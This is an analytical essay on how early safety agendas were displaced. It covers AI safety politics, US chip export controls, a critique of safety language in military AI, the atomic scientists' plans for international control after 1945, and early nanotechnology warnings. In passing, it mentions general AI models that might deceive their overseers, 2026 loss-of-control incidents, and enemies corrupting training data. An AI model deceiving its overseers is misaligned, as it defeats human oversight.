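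The signatories agree about Anthropic but about little else. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, wants AI development to stop, while Guillaume Verdon is a leading advocate of speeding it up. Critics who focus on AI ethics have a different complaint. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says Anthropic's safety policy always focused on distant catastrophes and neglected the ordinary harm that chatbots do now.

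Anthropic has long defended its strategy as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, the world is better off with safety-focused companies at the front than with only less careful ones. There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published a policy tying its precautions to its models' abilities in September 2023, eight months before sixteen companies promised something similar in Seoul. It also held back Mythos Preview. But each company that acts on this argument makes powerful AI more likely to arrive, which is what the argument assumes. A company can also use the argument to justify almost any release, because it can always point to a less careful rival. Dropping the pause commitments mattered because they would have limited this.

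Some commercial race would have happened without any of these founders. By 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were already publishing regularly, and their employers had more money than any start-up. But OpenAI released ChatGPT, and rivals hurried to respond. Safety-minded founders probably made the race start earlier, though nobody can measure by how much. Even a year or two would be a real loss if Bostrom was right that faster development leaves less time to solve the control problem.

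### Chip controls as a safety policy

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. There was a safety case for this. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, which few companies make and which officials can count. If a rival can't get them, the leader's advantage grows, and it has time for the six months of extra work in Bostrom's example.

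A longer lead helps only if the leader spends the extra time on safety. The controls can also defeat their purpose by making the rival more hostile. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, doubling a lead has no benefit if enmity also doubles.

People and funders from the AI safety movement played a traceable part in the policy. According to Wired reporting cited by Transformer, much of the work was done by a few officials who had overlapped at the White House science office and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank. One of them, Jason Matheny, had earlier studied existential risk at Bostrom's institute. Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND, another think tank that influenced the administration, as well as a fellowship that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder,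 so the outlet had little reason to exaggerate these links.

The officials also meant the October 2022 controls to slow China's military modernisation. Members of Biden's team told Axios privately that they calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. Safety advocates had joined a coalition whose larger partner wanted to stay ahead of China whether or not AI was dangerous. Some leading figures wanted both safety and a lead over rivals. In a 2024 essay, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that democracies build powerful AI quickly, restrict their rivals' chips, and offer AI's benefits to countries that gave up competing with them.

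The controls clearly changed how Chinese companies work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier restrictions, and how Chinese developers learned to do more with less computing power. It is less clear that the controls pushed China into a race for superintelligence. China's AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the economy, doesn't mention superintelligence, and Transformer found no concerted state effort to pool computing power for it. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of such a race becomes widely accepted.

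Once the controls existed, their supporters could not keep them tied to their original purpose, as *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes. Officials feared that AI would help people make weapons or attack computer networks, but they never defined "weaponisation". They regulated computing power instead, because they could measure it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued worldwide limits on chips and models. Within four months the new administration announced that it would withdraw them, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue.

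Gupta and Reddie argue that nobody had to show that the danger had fallen before the rules were relaxed. Without an agreed definition of the threat, officials and companies could bargain over competitiveness and call any convenient limit "security". They propose defining weaponisation by what a system can do or what someone intends to do with it, and testing systems directly for dangerous abilities. They also point out that computing power is a poor guide to military danger. Ukraine's armed forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200.

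This explains the reversal well, but a better definition might not have prevented it. A president who wants to sell chips can ignore a test result as easily as a threshold. The Ukrainian example is also more relevant to weapons than to loss of control. Early advocates expected loss of control to come from the most capable general systems, which still require enormous computing power. Policy has also moved in the other direction. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

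The rivalry over chips began before safety funders got involved. China started a national semiconductor fund of about $22 billion in 2014, and by early 2018 the US government had blocked two takeovers of chip companies on security grounds. CSET opened in 2019. Some restrictions would almost certainly have followed even without safety advocates. The advocates more plausibly influenced the timing of the restrictions and their focus on the chips that train frontier models, when few other people in Washington thought such models could be decisive.

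### Talk of extinction and military standards

The third charge concerns weapons. The 2023 *Nature* editorial against "fearmongering", which is on the AI Now Institute's website, also argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for one, and that this competition helps technology companies attract investment and resist regulation. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) developed this into a detailed argument that AI companies and safety organisations have weakened the standards protecting soldiers and civilians.

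Khlaaf and West begin with the question of how safe is safe enough. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail and whom it will hurt, but they can't decide how much harm a society should accept. Khlaaf and West take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and then pioneered risk analysis for power stations. Starr proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy the experts' job ended once they had measured the risk, and he saw it as a sign of autocracy if they also decided what was acceptable.

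Starr also distinguished two ways of valuing harm. One concentrates on individuals, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. The other concentrates on society as a whole and on events that kill many people. Democracies use both, but autocracies and armies lean towards the second to preserve the regime. Khlaaf and West see the same tendency in arguments that America must adopt military AI quickly to stay ahead of China, because doing so means accepting likely harm to particular soldiers and civilians for the sake of national advantage.

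No legislature has set an acceptable level of risk for AI. According to Khlaaf and West, AI companies and safety organisations set their own standards instead, and cited an arms race and speculative existential risks as justification. The companies and organisations also changed what engineering terms meant, which Khlaaf and West call "safety revisionism".

| Term | In safety engineering | In AI, according to Khlaaf and West |
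|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping a system from harming people or its surroundings in a particular use | Making a model follow human intentions, or limiting its dangerous abilities |
| Safety case | Evidence that a system meets a risk limit that others have already set | A way for developers to set their own targets, or to support vague claims |
| Red-teaming | A staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to it | Prompting a model to produce harmful answers |

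The change to safety cases matters most for their argument. When a safety case sets its own target, the developer chooses the standard it has to meet. Under one common engineering scale, a safety system may fail at most 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest level, and at most 0.01% at the highest. A developer's claim that its model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" contains no such number, so nobody can check it.

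General tests have a similar flaw, since a high score on puzzles shows little about whether a model can identify a military target. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use rather than certifying vehicles in general. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate large AI models for defence, but it tested general capabilities, and its successor was designed for rapid experimentation.

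Khlaaf and West's main example of the danger is Gaza. Israel's military used commercial AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although these models are known to be less accurate in Arabic. Their output could feed into other systems that recommended targets. Errors accumulate across these steps, so if transcription, translation and matching are each right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time. Another Israeli program estimated how many civilians were in an area from mobile phone signals, so it missed people whose phones were off and children who had none.

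Using general models also gives enemies new ways to attack, such as corrupting the public data that developers train the models on. Rushing to adopt these models to strengthen the country could therefore weaken it. Because civilian and military standards influence each other, lower standards could also spread to policing or energy. Khlaaf and West want legislatures, courts and civil society to set limits on acceptable harm, and armed forces to keep testing each system for its intended use under their older standards.

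The engineering part of this argument is strong whatever one thinks about extinction risk, but the historical part is weaker. Khlaaf and West treat AI companies and safety organisations as one group, though many of the companies wanted military contracts and many safety advocates opposed autonomous weapons. They cite a January 2025 article in which Amodei urged Trump to keep America's AI advantage, but they also quote Vance, who dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" while promoting rapid adoption. They argue that the new, vaguer meaning of safety made safety easier to dismiss. Even so, it is odd to hold safety advocates responsible for a policy whose supporters were rejecting their advice.

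Their older methods also work best when engineers know a system's purpose and can estimate how often it fails. Both are difficult with a general model that might deceive its overseers. Khlaaf and West regard such dangers as speculative, but the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 have made that view harder to defend.

Armed forces would have wanted AI even without safety advocates. The Pentagon was already using Google's AI in 2018, when more than 4,000 Google employees protested and the company decided not to renew the contract. Palantir and Scale AI, which sell software to the military, were warning about China and asking for larger defence budgets long before ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed their bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Commercial and political pressure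 explains these reversals better than fear of extinction does. Anthropic, the company most associated with that fear, was the one that refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026.

Safety advocates probably had more influence on how officials test AI than on whether armies buy it. Capability tests and red-teaming spread from AI companies and safety institutes into government. Without these methods, the Pentagon might have relied on its own stricter ones, or it might have bought the same models and tested them even less.

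## What happened to the atomic scientists' agenda after 1945?

Many of the scientists who built the atomic bomb also tried to prevent a nuclear arms race. They wanted governments to put atomic energy under international control before a second country had the bomb. Like the early AI safety circle, they understood a dangerous technology sooner than most politicians, and they lost their lead once governments saw what the technology could do for them. Enough time has passed since then to see which parts of such an agenda can return after a defeat.

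### A warning before Hiroshima

In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb programme, sent a warning to the US secretary of war. James Franck led the group and Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017).

*The "Franck Report"* (1945) rejects three ways of staying safe without an international agreement. Secrecy would fail because foreign physicists already knew the basic science. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had some of its own. Outproducing every rival would fail because having more bombs is no defence against a surprise attack. The report estimates that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The first Soviet test came in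 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Franck's group proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to give the weapon up if other countries accepted effective controls. The group thought that if the United States used the bomb on Japan without warning, few governments would trust it when it later proposed a ban. The group also outlined two kinds of control. Governments could ration uranium ore so tightly that nobody had enough for a bomb, which would also rule out nuclear power. Or they could allow unlimited production and track every pound of uranium.

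A government committee had already recommended on 1 June that the bomb be used on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It reconsidered on 21 June and stood by its recommendation. The scientists' forecast was accurate and reached the right officials, but it did not change the decision.

### A victory at home

After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public. About thirty of them went to Washington in the last three months of 1945, and they gave interviews, wrote articles and lobbied Congress. Their first target was a military-backed bill on who would run atomic energy in the United States. Most rank-and-file atomic scientists opposed it, although senior figures such as J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supported it.

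The rank-and-file scientists won when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the final say to a full-time civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave the armed forces an advisory committee. Wu (1972) notes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the Act also let a future treaty on international control override American law. But it banned sharing even industrial information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Wu thinks this ban may have made foreign governments doubt that the United States would ever give up its atomic monopoly.

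The scientists' domestic victory also hurt the push for international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) cites the historian Barton Bernstein, who found that American scientists put far more effort in 1946 into civilian control at home than into examining the plans for international control. The domestic fight also divided politicians by party. Conservatives who wanted the military to run atomic energy at home tended to side with the military against international control as well.

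### An authority that would own the uranium

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare an American plan. Its technical advisers worked under David Lilienthal, who chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency Selznick examined in his study of co-optation. Oppenheimer taught the other advisers the physics and led the drafting.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (formally the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, 1946) began as an attempt to design an inspection system, but it concludes that inspection could not be the main safeguard while nations ran their own atomic industries. A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. If countries could own such reactors, inspectors would have to find out what they did with the plutonium, whereas if only an international body could own them, anyone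 else who built one would be breaking the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The same applies to uranium, since the opening of an unauthorised mine would itself be a warning, which the report calls a "red light".

The plan therefore called for an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and the plants that made bomb material, and carry out all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other research and run safer power reactors under licence. The advisers wanted the authority to develop the technology as well as police it, because inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise new dangers. They also thought a job that only involved forbidding things would attract the kind of people who had joined Prohibition squads.

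The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that none gained a decisive advantage if the system collapsed. The plan couldn't rule out cheating, but it could give the world a warning. One of the planners imagined the ruler of "Ruritania" sending soldiers to seize a plant. The advisers estimated that Ruritania would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. In that time, the other countries could go to war with ordinary weapons and bomb the plant first.

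The plan's weakest part was its reliance on "denatured" fuel, which the authority was to supply to countries. This fuel would be mixed with another isotope so that it would work in a power reactor but not in a bomb. Other scientists objected as soon as the plan became public, and they were right that denaturing was unreliable. The reactors left under national control would have been more dangerous than the planners assumed.

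### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American plan at the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's proposal and insisted on changing it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, presented a rival plan.

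| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mining and refining | Run by the international authority | Largely left to private industry | No international ownership |
| Existing American bombs | Given up at a late stage, with no date | Given up once safeguards worked, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment for cheating | Left to governments | "Immediate, swift, and sure", possibly by atomic attack | Left to each country's own laws |
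| Security Council veto | Not discussed | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

The veto became the main subject of public dispute. Each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can block its decisions, and Baruch feared that a country caught cheating would block its own punishment. He thought there might be as little as three months' warning, which would leave no time for debate. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions. A year earlier, the United States had itself insisted on a veto, because Congress would not let an international body send American troops to war.

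Abolishing the veto would have gained Baruch very little. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Security Council agreed. But for the Soviet Union, the veto was its only protection in a body where the United States and its allies had a large majority. Soviet leaders could see how votes on punishment would likely go from the UN commission's vote on the American plan in December 1946, when ten members were in favour and only the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

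Baruch also wanted a survey of Soviet uranium and facilities as a first step. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned the most important Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process. Wallace compared it to asking a card player to reveal both of his good cards before the Americans decided whether to continue the game.

The talks continued without progress until November 1949, and the UN commission closed in 1952. Scientists had wanted international control to prevent atomic war, but in 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening atomic war to impose it. Under his ultimatum, the United States would drop atomic bombs on Soviet atomic facilities unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

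### Could any version have passed?

Zaidi and Dafoe studied the failure of international control at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, partly to find lessons for AI. They conclude that it was "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Stalin was fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945, and historians think he was unlikely to accept any international control. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed Soviet targets to bomb. The two sides also could not agree on the order of steps, because whichever side acted first would be vulnerable until the other followed.

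Most American officials didn't want an agreement badly enough to take such risks. They believed that the bomb gave them a long lead, and secrecy made that belief hard to challenge. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed that the air force could use 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart in 1948, a year before the first Soviet atomic test.

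Other accounts blame American choices more. Wu criticises American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. The historian Shane Maddock suspects that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. If so, its rejection shows little about how Moscow would have responded to a sincere offer. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945.

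Historians disagree partly because they know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, and partly because they imagine different alternatives to what happened. A better negotiator than Baruch could plausibly have kept the talks friendlier. But the original Acheson–Lilienthal plan still seems unlikely to have passed, because it too let the United States keep making bombs until some unspecified later stage, a feature that *Pravda* attacked. The atomic scientists' main proposal probably needed a different Soviet leader or much less hostility between the two countries, and the scientists could not bring about either.

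### The hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer

The Soviet test of 1949 led to a secret debate over whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as the bombs used on Japan. That October, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against building it. They thought holding back would show that the United States sincerely wanted to end the arms race, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy*.

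Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, also leading physicists, disagreed. They argued that control would work only in a completely open world like the one the Baruch Plan had envisaged, so an arms race was unavoidable until the two sides settled their political differences. The failure of the atomic scientists' own plan had become an argument for building the hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered work on it to go ahead in January 1950. The United States tested one in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. Nobody can know whether the Soviet Union would have matched American restraint, because the United States didn't try it.

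Officials had already begun to treat some scientists as security risks. In early 1948 the Justice Department considered prosecuting the physicist Leo Szilard for publishing an open letter to Stalin in favour of international control, and the FBI later collected more than 1,500 pages on Albert Einstein. In the best-known case, the Atomic Energy Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance in December 1953. It based its charges on both his past links with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. At a hearing the next spring, Teller testified that he would rather see the country's vital interests in other hands. The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, and the commission agreed in June 1954.

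Some of the charges had a basis, since Oppenheimer admitted that he had lied to security officers during the war. But his consulting contract was due to end the day after the commission's decision, so removing his clearance did almost nothing to protect secrets. It did show other advisers that opposing a weapon could later count against them.

The commission that judged Oppenheimer was the civilian body that scientists had campaigned for in 1946, but they had little control over what it did. Civilian control did not slow the production of bombs. The world had fewer than 20 in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, most of them American. In 1954 a new law also opened nuclear power to private companies and made the commission responsible for both promoting the industry and regulating its safety. These jobs could conflict, because expensive safety measures could make the industry harder to promote.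 Congress did not separate them until 1974, when it gave safety regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Experts against experts

Scientists regained influence in the later 1950s by making a smaller demand, an end to nuclear tests. The public could understand the danger of fallout. The British physicist Joseph Rotblat calculated that the United States was greatly understating it, and in 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started an appeal for a complete test ban. About 2,000 American scientists signed within two weeks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*.

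Other scientists worked inside the government. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as advisers. Advisers such as George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner could now argue for a test ban to presidents in person. They accepted nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. Someone who wanted to abolish the arsenal would have had trouble getting such a job. An adviser could, however, argue that the arsenal was already good enough to make more tests unnecessary.

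Rubinson's *Redefining Science* and earlier dissertation, *Containing science*, describe how the government resisted both groups. It questioned the loyalty of some scientists who made moral arguments. When scientists made purely technical arguments, officials promoted equally technical objections from scientists who favoured nuclear weapons. At other times the government tried to co-opt its critics' arguments. Many scientists also saw themselves as objective and apolitical, which made it awkward for them to campaign.

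The technical dispute was mostly about whether countries could cheat on a test ban without being caught. A test in the air spreads radioactive material that other countries can detect, but a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake. In 1957 Teller and Lawrence warned Eisenhower that the Soviet Union could test in secret. Politicians who weren't physicists couldn't easily judge whether they or Wiesner were right, so they could pick whichever expert supported the policy they wanted. Meetings between American and Soviet scientists didn't settle the matter. Barth found in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the experts disagreed along national lines about what their instruments could detect and how to interpret the data.

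Wiesner and Pauling faced a different problem from Oppenheimer's in 1954. Nobody had to silence them, because Teller was equally qualified and his opposition weakened the claim that science favoured a ban. Scientists who had gained influence by offering neutral expertise were especially vulnerable to this kind of disagreement.

### What came back in the 1960s

In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, all of which they could monitor from outside each other's territory. The treaty avoided the dispute over underground tests by leaving them legal. It followed years of effort to negotiate a complete ban, according to the National Security Archive (2003). Inspection was still the obstacle, as it had been in 1946, because the Soviet Union would not accept as many inspections as the Americans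 wanted.

Teller told the Senate that signing the treaty was a mistake, and the air force general Curtis LeMay saw military disadvantages in it, as Time reported. The Senate still approved it, 80 to 19. Most military leaders supported it, on the understanding that the United States would keep testing underground and maintain its weapons laboratories.

Bridger, in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, treats the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty as the high point of elite physicists' efforts to use their influence for arms control. Rubinson, by contrast, sees the Cold War as a consistent defeat for scientists who opposed nuclear weapons. Both descriptions fit, because the scientists wanted to reduce fallout and to slow the arms race. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, although France and China didn't sign it and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It hardly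 slowed the arms race, since both superpowers continued to test new designs underground for decades. It also removed the public's most visible reason to object to the tests.

International control also returned in a weaker form in 1957, when the International Atomic Energy Agency opened to promote peaceful uses of nuclear energy and check that countries did not divert material to weapons. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls the agency much weaker than the authority proposed in 1946. It owns no mines and has no monopoly on dangerous work, so it relies mainly on inspection, which Oppenheimer and his colleagues had thought inadequate.

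The non-proliferation treaty of 1968 gave the agency a larger job. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to peaceful technology. The five countries that already had the weapons could keep them, and promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The atomic scientists had wanted the same rules for everyone, starting with the country that had the bomb, but the treaty put most of the burden on countries without nuclear weapons.

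The Non-Proliferation Treaty passed for reasons that would have disappointed many of the atomic scientists. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Scientists had supplied ideas for inspection and control, but those ideas became policy when they served the two strongest states. The treaty still achieved a good deal. Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons have not. The exceptions include India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which are all now outside the treaty.

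### How far the comparison goes

Hatz reviewed 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and argues that the comparison can be useful. People working on AI can borrow concepts such as deterrence, avoid approaches that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. They can also benefit from learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. Hatz accepts the common objection that the two technologies differ. Nuclear weapons are one narrow kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, and its software is hard for inspectors to find. Experts also disagree far more about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

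Some of the differences affect how easily an agenda can be displaced. In the 1940s the US government funded nearly all atomic research and controlled the secrets, so it could exclude a critic by withdrawing a clearance. An AI researcher who loses a government's trust can still work for a company or a university, and one who loses a company's trust can speak to the public. But the atomic scientists did not have to compete with an industry that already made money from the bomb.

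AI governance may be more likely to repeat the failure of 1946 than the successes of the 1960s. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, extra nuclear weapons add little to its security, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits. Zaidi and Dafoe see no equivalent point for AI, where a better system might always bring a further advantage. The 1963 treaty also depended on countries being able to detect each other's tests from a distance, and a training run inside a data centre produces no fallout for them to detect.

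Other differences make cooperation on AI look easier. The United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew little about each other. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that today's great powers had more in common and more reason to cooperate, although they wrote this in 2021, before the American controls on chip exports. They also warned that early nuclear history is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

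Many newer proposals copy only the nuclear system's control of a scarce material, with advanced chips in place of uranium. Baker, in one of the studies that Hatz reviews, thinks this could make an AI treaty about as manageable to verify as a nuclear one. Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on computing hardware, but they point out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. They add that people can copy a leaked model as often as they like, unlike a stolen kilogram of uranium.

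## What happened to early nanotechnology warnings after public funding?

Unlike the atomic scientists, who warned about a bomb a few weeks from its first test, the American engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 about machines that nobody knew how to build and nobody has built since. The US government later spent billions of dollars on "nanotechnology", a word Drexler had made famous, but almost none of the money went to research on those machines or their dangers.

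### Machines that build atom by atom

Drexler imagined a machine he called an assembler. *The Nanotechnology Revolution* (Keiper, 2003) explains that it would be about the size of a molecule and could arrange atoms in almost any way the laws of nature allow. A single assembler would take far too long to make anything useful, so assemblers would first have to copy themselves. If each made a copy every hour, one assembler would become a million in 20 hours and a trillion in 40. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* describes a vat in which assemblers grow a rocket engine in less than a day.

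The same ability makes assemblers dangerous, because one that escaped and could feed on ordinary matter might keep multiplying. In a passage quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler imagined artificial "bacteria" that could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this "grey goo". Drexler concluded that humanity could not risk certain kinds of accident with assemblers, much as Bostrom later argued about superintelligence. Drexler also thought people might abuse the technology.

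The Foresight Institute, which Drexler helped found, tried to prepare for this by holding a workshop on research policy. The workshop led to the safety rules in Jacobstein's *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (2006).

### A wider word and a bigger budget

By 2003 scientists were using "nanotechnology" for two things. Most meant materials science, particularly the study of particles and coatings that have useful properties because they are very small. Companies were already putting such particles into sunscreen, stain-resistant clothing and tennis equipment. According to Keiper, a National Science Foundation official even told Congress that photography was a form of nanotechnology.

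The government also used the wider meaning of nanotechnology to decide what to fund. The Clinton administration launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research across federal agencies. Officials counted work on structures roughly 1 to 100 nanometres in size (a nanometre is a billionth of a metre) as nanotechnology, according to the National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002). That definition would include an assembler, but it also included much existing chemistry, physics and electronics. The table's first five figures come from the same review, and the last comes from its successor, the council's *A Matter of Size* (2006).

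| Fiscal year | Federal spending on nanotechnology |
|---|---|
| 1999 | $255 million |
| 2000 | $270 million |
| 2001 (the initiative's first year) | $464 million |
| 2002 | $605 million (estimate) |
| 2003 | $710 million (request) |
| 2005 | about $1.1 billion |

Some of this growth came from existing research budgets. Officials told the reviewers that 25% to 30% of the $140 million increase in 2002 came from reclassifying or reallocating existing research funds. In the 2003 request, only the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health asked for new money. Their increases made up $24 million of the proposed $105 million increase, so at least three-quarters of that year's growth would have come from existing budgets. These figures are better evidence of relabelling than keyword counts, but they can't show how much of the transferred money paid for new projects and how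 much paid for the same work under a new name.

The promises remained grand even though most of the research was modest. The initiative's first website announced that it was "Leading to the Next Industrial Revolution", as Gallo (2009) notes in *The Discursive and Operational Foundations of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*. Gallo describes how the National Science Foundation had long built political support by giving grants to many universities and linking basic research to national prosperity. A broad definition of nanotechnology suits that strategy because it gives more researchers a reason to defend the programme.

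### How Congress changed the question

In May 2003 the House of Representatives passed the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, a bill to put the programme into law. The version reported by a House committee called for a study of "molecular manufacturing", Drexler's name for production by assemblers. Reviewers would try to agree on whether it was feasible and, if so, when it might become commercially possible and what research it would need. In April, Foresight's president, Christine Peterson, had testified about molecular manufacturing to the House Science Committee.

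Committee members also argued about grey goo. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003), two Democrats wanted to reserve 5% of research funds for studying social and ethical questions, the same share as in the Human Genome Project. The Republican chairman preferred to make such questions part of the research itself, and the final law set no fixed share.

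President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* on 3 December 2003. It authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and changed what the reviewers had to study.

| | House bill | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Technical study | Whether molecular manufacturing is feasible, how soon, and what research it needs | Whether "molecular self-assembly" is feasible for manufacturing |
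| Name of the safety study | "Safe nanotechnology" | "Responsible development" |
| Safety study covers self-replicating machines | Yes | Yes |
| Safety study covers the distribution of molecular manufacturing | Yes | No |

In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves, as water molecules do in a snowflake. Manufacturers were already using it, so Congress had replaced an open question with one that specialists could answer immediately.

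Two industry analysts thought the wording was a blunder, but Howard Lovy argued in Nanobot's *Nano's got a brand-new bag* (2003) that people who understood the subject had chosen it carefully. Suspicion fell on the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade association that, according to Energy Daily's *House Approves Nanotechnology Bill* (2003), had been at the forefront of getting the bill passed. The New Atlantis, a journal on technology and society, recounts that an Alliance official admitted to a reporter that the group had approached Senator John McCain's staff to have the study removed. The Alliance's president, Mark Modzelewski, dismissed talk of a "devious cabal" but defended the outcome. He said that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions", as quoted in the Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT*.

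The Alliance may not have been the only cause. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Senate's bill set up two research centres where the House bill had two studies, so negotiators could have dropped the molecular manufacturing study in an ordinary compromise. But the final Act contains two centres and two studies, and a compromise doesn't explain why Congress kept the technical study and changed its question to one with a known answer. The Alliance's request is the best available explanation for that, although most of the evidence comes from writers who sympathised with Drexler.

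Some of the early warnings stayed in the federal law, which required officials to consider self-replicating machines and the use of nanotechnology in developing AI "which exceeds human capacity". The law thus mentioned the main subject of AI safety in 2003, when the AI safety circle consisted of little more than Yudkowsky's institute and a few philosophers. There is no sign that this clause led to any notable research on AI safety.

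### What the reviewers concluded

In a chapter of *A Matter of Size* (2006), a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found self-assembly feasible for materials and simple devices. It doubted that self-assembly alone could make complicated products, because the process has no way of correcting errors. If one join in 10,000 goes wrong, a device with 100 joins will be perfect 99% of the time, but one with 100,000 joins will be perfect less than once in 20,000 attempts.

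The committee then chose to consider the question Congress had removed. It found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key ideas in a laboratory. Nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient such manufacturing might become. The committee compared this kind of work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 theory of space rockets, which later engineers put into practice, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. It recommended funding researchers who could test the theory with experiments.

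The Alliance did not prevent an official assessment, and the assessment did not dismiss Drexler. But about three years later, The New Atlantis reported that no federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, or even to the basic experiments the committee had recommended.

### Three explanations

Drexler (2004), in *Nanotechnology*, blamed a "funding coalition". He argued that specialists from many fields called their unrelated research "nanotechnology" to share in the excitement about atom-by-atom construction. In his account, they then worried that public concern about the dangers of such construction would threaten their grants, so they tried to exclude the original idea from the field. Keiper also thought mainstream researchers feared that Drexler would make their more modest work look fantastical or dangerous.

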